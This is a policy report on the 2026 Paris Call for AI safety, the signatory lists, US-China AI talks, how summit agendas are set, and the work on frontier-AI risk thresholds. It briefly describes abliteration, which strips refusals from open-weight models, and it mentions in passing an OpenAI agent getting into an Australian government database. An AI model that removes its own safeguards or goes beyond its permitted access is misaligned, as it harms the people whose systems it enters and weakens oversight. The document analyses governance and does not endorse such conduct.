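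### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives, researchers and experts, in person at the Élysée Palace or by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the same text under a different title, and its list of signatories differs from the one in early press reports.

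No clause has a date, although the signatories wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". A few contain something outsiders could measure, or refer to someone who would oversee the work.

| Promise | Who made it | Measure | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | Governments, researchers and developers | None | None |
| Publishing the findings of evaluations | All signatories | A standardised format, not yet defined | None |
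| Complying with safety standards | All signatories | Standards that national authorities set or recognise | Those authorities |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | None | None |
| Supporting outside evaluation | Developers | None | None |
| Mechanisms for shutting models down | Developers | None | None |
| Clear internal governance | Developers | None | "Independent oversight", by nobody named |
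| Sharing information about incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | None | None |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | None | None |

**Evaluation.** The signatories are "committed to establishing" the common framework, which does not exist yet. It would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. It would therefore cover the dangers that ministers described in Seoul. Common technical standards would support the framework, and the signatories saw a role for the existing network of AI safety institutes in making results comparable.

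They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which "could" include test methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Each signatory can apparently decide which findings are sensitive, and the most worrying results, for example on biological weapons, are the most likely to stay secret. Even so, this is one of the easier promises to check, because anyone can see whether the repository exists.

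**Standards and outside testing.** The toughest wording in the text is a commitment to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". National authorities would set or recognise the standards and oversee compliance, with independent third-party evaluation. But the commitment depends on national rules, so it adds little in countries where companies already have to follow strict standards or where no standards exist.

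The separate paragraph on developers is weaker. In it, companies promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore argue that it is already keeping its promise. The signatories did not explain how the two passages fit together. The leaders who launched the Call for Control had asked for evaluators to have "sufficient access", but the Paris Call contains no such standard.

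**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers promised fail-safe ways of shutting down any model operations "within their control", including while they are training a model or using it internally. This is important because it covers incidents with unreleased models, which testing before deployment would miss. The text does not specify when a company must use a shutdown mechanism, how fast it must work, or who would test it.

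The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. People can remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which alters the model's internals so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this danger and "the importance of addressing that risk" while keeping the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, but they did not promise any particular measure. The signatories included Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which both distribute open models.

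**Internal governance and liability.** Developers recognised the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, but did not commit to having one in place. Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They presented this partly as a way to give companies legal certainty.

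**Incident alerts.** The signatories said they were committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and called rapid alerts "essential". On the details, they wrote only that they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to help them classify incidents in the same way and share "timely information" about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and early signs of serious harm. They did not define "serious" or "timely". This falls some way short of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, all of them signatories, had asked for at the Security Council less than seven weeks earlier.

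**Whistleblowers.** Governments "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks. People with reasonable grounds should be able to do so without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the clearest new duty that governments accepted. A parliament or journalist could ask each government whether its channel exists, though in practice protecting people from being fired would also require employment law.

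The Paris Call covers what happens inside a company in more detail than the Seoul Commitments do, particularly for unreleased models and employees who raise concerns. But it lacks the most important parts of the Seoul Commitments, a risk threshold and a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The Seoul promise still applies to companies that signed both texts, and the Paris Call mentions it without repeating it.

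### Does it "lack teeth"?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, said that it does. The report also noted the absence of shared risk limits. CeSIA had made a fuller case against voluntary promises after the New Delhi summit, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), arguing that such principles were bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It wanted common red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and a body to verify that countries and companies respect them.

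On the day of the meeting, Macron had described it more favourably, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and making developers more responsible. That was an overstatement, because the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign.

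CeSIA is right about the text, which sets no penalty for a company that never builds a shutdown mechanism or a government that never opens a whistleblower channel. The signatories' best reply is that national authorities could impose penalties, since the clause on standards makes those authorities responsible for oversight. The Paris Call would then be useful mainly as a shared outline for national laws, but the signatories did not promise to pass any.

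### Plans for an international institution

CeSIA's preferred model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which develops safety standards for nuclear power and sends experts to evaluate and inspect. Guterres supported the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as early as 2023. CeSIA accepted that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but thought that some methods of control and verification could carry over. The main difficulty is that AI models are harder to inspect than enriched uranium, which is a physical material that inspectors can measure. A model is a computer file that can be copied, and its dangerous abilities may be discovered only after long testing. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a large data centre, but this would not show whether a particular model was safe.

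Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a different model in September, saying that a "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the financial system and coordinate national regulators, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and had spoken with other G20 countries about AI safety the Friday before. He said the board would evaluate models before their release. This would be a much bigger job than the Financial Stability Board's, because that board does not examine banks itself. Companies or governments would also have to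 hand over unreleased models.

The Paris Call, which Canada signed seven weeks later, does not mention the board. France also signed, as did Japan and Britain according to the Dutch government's list. The closest these four G7 members came to such a board was a promise of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", in a passage about incidents rather than tests.

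Britain's plan is at an even earlier stage. After the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. But Britain would need the agreement of an American government that rejects global rules.

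On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His was the only proposal with a deadline, but as secretary-general he cannot require countries to act on it. The deadline falls five months after the Geneva summit and during Britain's G20 presidency, so governments will have at least two occasions to take up the proposal before then.

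### Talks between the United States and China

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued such steps as a way to keep problems from escalating.

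On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

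EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel without these details could still be useful in an emergency, if only because each side would know whom to call. But until the two sides agree on what counts as a serious incident, either could fail to report one without breaking the agreement.

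Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

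The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, but described it in two ways in the same interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would leave smaller operations to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

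Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

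## Which states and companies sign, and which stay out?

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 are the only main texts that both the United States and China have endorsed. Neither country is on the published lists of signatories to the Call for Control or the Paris Call, the two 2026 texts that deal directly with severe risks from frontier AI.

| | Bletchley Declaration (Nov 2023) | Seoul Declaration (21 May 2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May 2024) | Paris Statement (Feb 2025) | New Delhi Declaration (Feb 2026) | Call for Control (list of 21 Sept 2026) | Paris Call (list of 10 Nov 2026) |
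|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Commission president) | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
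| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A "no" in the table doesn't always mean a refusal to sign. The Seoul leaders' session was a small meeting that did not include China or India. China sent officials to the ministers' session the next day but did not endorse the ministers' statement. Le Monde Informatique warned readers not to confuse a missing signature on the Call for Control with opposition. France, for example, was missing from the launch list in September, but seven weeks later it hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, which credits the Call for Control with helping to prepare the way.

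Rather different groups of countries signed the two texts of 2026. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore signed only the first, while Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed only the second.

### Why the counts differ

Most of the conflicting totals come from counting at different times, or from counting different things.

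The first count of signatories for the New Delhi summit was 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Dawn reported only the 86 countries. A few days later, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries, including every G7 member, and the EU. If the second organisation was still on the list, the total was 91, the same figure the Indian government's magazine printed in March. So three more countries probably joined in the week after the summit.

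The Call for Control began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders outnumbered countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries, using the version on the Dutch government's website. By 2 November the total was about 30, according to the Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

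The signatories of the Paris Call are harder to establish, because two governments published different lists and both said that everyone listed had signed on Monday 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last edited that evening, names six governments and ten companies. It says the text is open to new endorsements "and is being updated". The next morning, the Dutch government published a list of nine governments and nine companies, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Stanciuc still reported six governments and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, matching the Canadian list.

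The Dutch list is later, so its count of nine governments is the better figure. Nobody seems to have explained what happened to Sakana AI, which may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. The Dutch version also adds the word "verification" to the areas where the signatories want immediate results, which matters to anyone who hopes that governments will check what companies do.

### Which companies signed

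Sixteen companies made the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK Government last updated its list.

| Company | Seoul Commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral AI, Cohere | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon | Yes, May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, by February 2025 | No |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Yes, May 2024 | No |
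| MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | Yes, by February 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) | No | No |
| Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | No | Yes |
| Sakana AI | No | On the Canadian list only |

The Seoul list includes more frontier developers than the Paris Call. It has all the leading American developers and three Chinese ones, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which make some of China's strongest models. No Chinese company signed the Paris Call, and several of the companies that did, such as the AI video company Synthesia, do not build the general-purpose models that the text is mainly about.

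A company's signature can partly make up for its government's absence. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but three of the most important American developers did, and their promises cover their work in American data centres. Google, Meta and xAI operate under the same government but have made no such promises in Paris.

### Paris, 2025: two refusals

Neither the American nor the British government gave exact reasons for refusing to sign the Paris Statement when the summit ended, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The American reasons are fairly clear from Vice-President JD Vance's speech there. He said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that international rules should "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". He also criticised cooperation with China and objected to foreign governments "tightening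 the screws" on American technology companies.

This is an odd objection to the Paris Statement, which regulated nobody. The statement's full title includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, thought the vocabulary was the problem. She told Computer Weekly she was not surprised that the Trump administration turned down a commitment to more inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI.

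Britain first said it would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", a reason that could justify refusing almost anything. The government then added that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Its complaint was that the text did not go far enough, whereas the United States feared that international rules would go too far.

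Tennison questioned the British account, asking whether the government had specific objections or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the refusal put Britain's reputation as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI at risk. But Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made much the same criticism of the statement as the government had, saying that it failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits.

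Britain's later decisions only partly support its explanation. It signed the Paris Call, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which addresses national security less than the text Britain had refused to sign a year earlier. Relations with Washington are more consistent with the New Delhi decision, since the United States also endorsed that declaration, but they do not explain why Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States.

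### The United States and China on the 2026 texts

The United States made its clearest statement on frontier safety at the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call for Control. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Tech leaders to UN* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

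This objection applies directly to the Call for Control, whose signatories want UN members to explore creating an international institution. It applies less well to the Paris Call, which leaves safety standards to national authorities and creates no global body. Bessent's presence at the Paris discussions suggests that the administration was not boycotting the subject. It may have disliked the promise of "strict compliance" with standards, or the prospect of foreign regulators setting them for American companies. Vance's complaint in 2025 suggests this.

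China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, raised a different objection, telling governments not to form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology or press others to choose a camp. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and that major powers should not use it to pursue "digital hegemony". He also wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies.

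Fu was speaking about AI diplomacy in general and did not give these as reasons for rejecting either text. They do fit China's record of endorsing the texts with a wide and mixed group of signatories and staying out of the Seoul texts, which the United States and its allies dominated. They fit the Call for Control less well, because Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were on its launch list and its proposed institution would grow out of the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. If so, China could have supported the third demand without changing its position. Perhaps it did not want to join a text that others had written, or to accept independent testing of Chinese models by foreign evaluators, but it has not said so.

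Russia was closer to the United States on one point. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, "Security Council discusses responses to AI development and security risks").

### Why Washington could sign in New Delhi

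On 20 February 2026, the day before the New Delhi Declaration came out, Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". The United States then endorsed the declaration.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Kratsios had been more precise at the UN in September 2025, when he rejected efforts "by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The New Delhi Declaration's initiatives are voluntary and it gives no international body control, so a government can take note of a charter on access to AI without agreeing to outside regulation of its companies.

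Washington also had something to gain. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration prefers to set standards through exports, because American practices become the standard without a treaty if other countries build their AI on American chips, models and software. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and for being open to Chinese influence. The New Delhi summit brought together nearly 90 governments that wanted access to AI, many of them possible customers, and its declaration was about spreading the technology. The United States signed its bilateral text with India the same week.

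The Paris Statement had less of this and more of what the administration disliked, including concerns about market concentration and support for new UN bodies on AI. The American signature in 2026 therefore reflects a change in the text and is not evidence that the administration had changed its views.

### Many signatures or firmer promises?

About 90 governments endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that names no severe risk. Nine governments signed the Paris Call, which names several and asks companies to build shutdown mechanisms. Governments seem to have to choose between a weak text that many will sign and a stronger one that few will.

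The number of signatories is only part of the explanation, though. The Seoul Ministerial Statement had the support of 27 countries and the EU despite its detailed passages on severe risks. The United States endorsed it under President Biden, then refused the much milder Paris Statement nine months later under President Trump. The change of president explains that reversal. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm even though its 28 countries included both the United States and China, but its promises were vague. No summit text so far has combined the support of both countries with a clear description of severe risks and specific promises.

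Supporters of a broad text can argue that it keeps the two powers in the same process and gives every country a stake in it. Risks from AI also cross borders. An open-weight model published in one country can run in any other, so a small group of countries cannot contain it alone. But if signing doesn't require a country to change anything, other governments have little to hold it to later.

A narrow text lets willing governments start without waiting for reluctant ones, and others can join once it works. The Call for Control grew from 20 countries to about 30 in six weeks. The weakness of the two 2026 texts is that the countries with the most advanced AI industries have not signed them. Even if nine governments agree on excellent rules for frontier models, those rules would apply to very few frontier developers.

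How much it matters who signs depends on the promise. Sharing incident alerts is useful even among a few participants, because each report helps those who receive it, whatever Google or DeepSeek does. The same is true of common test methods and channels for whistleblowers. For these, the narrow text is better, and there is no good reason to wait for the United States or China. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is different, since a competitor outside the agreement could release a similar one. That kind of limit needs both countries, and the New Delhi Declaration included both but contained no such limit.

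National law gives a small group of countries somewhat more influence than its size suggests. Britain, France, Japan and Canada are large markets, and a foreign developer that wants to sell there has to follow their laws whether or not its own government has signed an agreement. The Paris Call would bind foreign developers in this way only if those governments wrote its standards into law.

### Civil society and poorer countries

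Critics have said since Bletchley that a few rich governments and companies do most of the talking. Computer Weekly noted that the first two summits both drew criticism for a lack of inclusivity. At the Security Council, Fu warned against AI becoming a game only rich countries can play.

The lists partly support the critics. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country among the nine governments on the Paris Call. The Canadian list has four organisations in its civil society category: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. They are research and policy bodies, and none exists to represent workers, consumers or people AI has already harmed. The Dutch list has no civil society category.

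The people who know how to test frontier models work in a few places, so it is reasonable for a technical agreement on how to run tests to begin with them. But their expertise is a poor reason to leave others out of decisions about which risks are acceptable, because the people who bear those risks may live elsewhere. For example, Australia has no leading frontier developer, yet an OpenAI agent got into one of its government databases.

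Governments can also reply that the summits have already become more inclusive. India was the first developing country to host one, tens of thousands of people came, and far more governments endorsed the result than in any earlier year. This answers the complaint about attendance better than the complaint about influence, because the New Delhi text offered little to countries that came for access to AI.

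Some poorer countries also care about safety as well as access. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence against AI risks. He argued against both too much regulation and too little. Kenya and South Africa joined the Call for Control at its launch, before Britain, France or Japan had signed either of the 2026 texts. Including more countries would not necessarily have weakened the texts on safety.

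### Do companies write their own rules?

Companies have a large say in what they promise. Those that made the Seoul Commitments set their own risk thresholds. Developers signed the Paris Call alongside the governments that are supposed to oversee them, and promised to support outside testing in line with "existing practices". A week after the Security Council meeting, leading AI and technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

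Along the same lines, Amba Kak described the New Delhi agenda as "AI-industry approved", and Marcus objected that the Paris Statement contained "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked who gains when there is no regulation: "Is it eight billionaires or the other eight billion people?"

The companies have two good answers. First, they know things about their models that nobody else does, including which safeguards fail, so rules written without them could easily miss the real dangers. Second, some of their leaders have asked governments to act. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and both he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted states to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, concluded that companies were saying "it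 cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world".

A company can ask for rules in a speech without giving up much, and doing so does not show that it would accept a rule that delayed its next model. Companies' expertise does not justify giving them a veto, either. Drug companies know more about their drugs than regulators do, but regulators still require the evidence and make the decision. AI companies can supply test results and explain what is technically possible while governments decide how much risk to allow. The Seoul ministers intended something like this when they planned thresholds of their own, but until governments set them, the only thresholds in the summit process are the ones companies chose for themselves.

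## Who sets the agenda, and who follows it up?

The host government sets the agenda of each summit. It chooses the theme, sends the invitations, drafts the declaration and negotiates the wording with other governments. The series has no permanent secretariat, the office that in most international organisations keeps the files, prepares drafts and reminds members what they promised. The next host can continue a summit's unfinished work or drop it.

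### How a host prepares a summit

Britain published its objectives for the Bletchley Park summit on 4 September 2023, about two months ahead. The Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and others then hosted discussions with a wider group than the summit had room for. In the last week of October, the government issued its discussion paper on frontier AI and a guide to safety practices, and seven developers published their own safety policies. The roughly 150 attendees therefore worked from the host's definition of the subject and background reading.

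According to the UK Government's summary, participants also discussed more ambitious policies and agreed to return to them in South Korea and France. Some wanted governments to test models early in training runs, or to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users. Another idea was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Nobody was responsible for bringing these ideas back. Ministers in Seoul took up capability thresholds, but no later summit text contains a plan for tests during training or a permitted rate of failure. A promise about shutting models down appeared three years later in the Paris Call, which is not part of the summit series.

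France prepared on a larger scale. With India as co-chair, it convened a working group on AI governance that included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes seven months of meetings to look for points of consensus and map the field.

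The final stage of the declaration was much quicker. The Council of the European Union opened its vote on the text on 5 February 2025, extended the procedure twice and finished the next evening, four days before the summit began. On 7 February it sent delegations the statement "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to the title (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Transformer, the newsletter that had leaked a draft the week before, found the final version identical to it (*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). Nothing said at the summit changed the text, and negotiators also settled the New Delhi wording before that summit.

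Powerful guests can press a host before that point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary on Paris cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, France gave way at most on existential risk, because the statement covers energy use and the UN's new bodies. France may not have needed persuading to leave existential risk out. Bouverot, the French envoy, had dismissed the idea as science fiction, and banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

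The host also controls the timetable and the rooms. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the French programme had no session for them to report on this. Participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations in hotels around Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. That is a little too strong, since the official "Trust in AI" track had a working group on safety, but the organisers did not use the summit to check whether companies had kept their Seoul promises.

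Letting each host set its own agenda can help broaden the series. Energy use, jobs and neglected languages were added because France and India cared about them, and a secretariat set up in 2023 might have limited the summits to the interests of the governments that created it. But when a government promises to do something by a later summit, the host of that summit has no obligation to ask whether it was done.

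### Geneva 2027

Switzerland became the next host by volunteering. Albert Rösti, the minister for environment, transport, energy and communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits and expressed his country's interest in Paris, according to the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government. Officials then prepared the bid in close contact with India, and the Council left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (*AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced it there in February, adding that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). This cooperation between successive hosts is the closest thing the summits have to an institutional memory.

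The Swiss government published its plans on 12 August in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026). The two priorities are opportunity and trustworthy use, and the stated aim is to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the meeting. The plan does not name a particular danger or promise a particular agreement. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications explains that the framework should stay open enough to take account of new developments in a fast-moving field. That is sensible ten months before the summit, given how much happened in the three months after the announcement. It also allows Switzerland to decide late whether governments will discuss loss of control at all.

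The physicist Fabiola Gianotti will organise the summit as the government's Delegate. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and was the first person to serve two full terms as its head. She will shape the summit's position and practical focus, attract senior participants and encourage initiatives that could come out of it. Rösti's ministry leads the preparations, together with the foreign and economic ministries, and Gianotti coordinates the overall effort. CERN is a good background for this, because its members have paid for a common scientific programme for decades. But her appointment is for the 2027 summit, and the announcement gives her no role in following up its results.

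The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, funded from the existing federal budget and by third parties. The government says sponsors will have no influence on the strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This rule is useful because the meeting is about companies that may also be sponsors, although companies can influence a summit through their expertise without paying. Rösti told a conference in September that the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

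Preparations have been fairly open so far. On 1 April about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society met in Zurich at the Swiss government's invitation to discuss possible outcomes, and two of the officials responsible for the summit moderated (Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026)). The organisers' report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), recorded repeated calls for transparency about who sets the agenda, how the host selects participants and how their contributions affect the outcome. At a separate workshop, described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, five regional groups discussed questions including what would make commitments meaningful. The preliminary "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Taking part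 does not guarantee influence, since France also consulted for seven months and many of those it consulted found the resulting statement empty.

Rösti indicated his own priorities in July at the UN's Global Dialogue, where he spoke for an internet freedom coalition of about forty countries. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he wanted the summit to stress participation by all countries, including developing ones, and better links between rule-making, science and practical use. He did not mention weapons or loss of control.

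The Swiss parliament may push him further. Members of every parliamentary group have submitted a motion calling for greater ambition and matching funding, and the government, after some hesitation, has recommended that parliament accept it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, describes the aims in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* ("The Geneva AI summit must deliver results"; Andrey, 2026). He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as exists for nuclear energy and large banks, along with standards and independent testing capacity. Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do the testing, and Geneva could become the place where countries negotiate rules for the most critical AI, as Basel is for banking. Andrey is campaigning for the motion, so he may overstate the government's enthusiasm. Even so, the government's support makes it more likely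 that severe risks will be on the agenda in June.

### What happened to the thresholds?

Ministers in Seoul promised to work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but they did not say who would write the first draft.

The OECD did most of the follow-up work. In the summer of 2024 it held a public consultation on how governments or companies could set thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed them (OECD, *Seeking your views*). It then worked with the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to survey experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society responded to at least some of the 98 statements.

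The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds depend on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is easy to count but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, while red lines mark capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Risk thresholds depend on the estimated probability and severity of harm, which are closest to what people care about but which nobody can measure reliably.

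Most experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and public authorities could enforce, and they thought a company that exceeded one should disclose it publicly. Experts disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what a company should do after crossing one, besides reporting it. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The survey may understate that doubt because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, they never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and presenting 98 statements about thresholds may have implied that they were.

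An expert group discussed the first results in November 2024. Its minutes, OECD (2025), compare thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where risk rises sharply above a certain value. Some members also distinguished between how much a model would help someone build a weapon, which testers can investigate empirically, and how much help is too much, which is a value judgement for ministers to make in a democracy. Three months before the summit, governments had a clear description of the decision they needed to make, but no proposal to vote on. The nearest thing to one came from a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, whose *AI risk thresholds* recommended that the countries meeting in Paris take the first joint steps towards international thresholds.

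The subject did come up at a two-hour side event in the suburb of Palaiseau, three days before the Paris summit opened. The OECD and the British AI safety institute organised it, and the programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear industry's international agency, among others. They compared AI with aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Several participants thought frontier AI was too new and too general for such a number, since there are few past incidents to count and no fixed list of uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

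According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the discussions "started this urgent process". Ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. It ends with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and gives an email address for anyone working on them.

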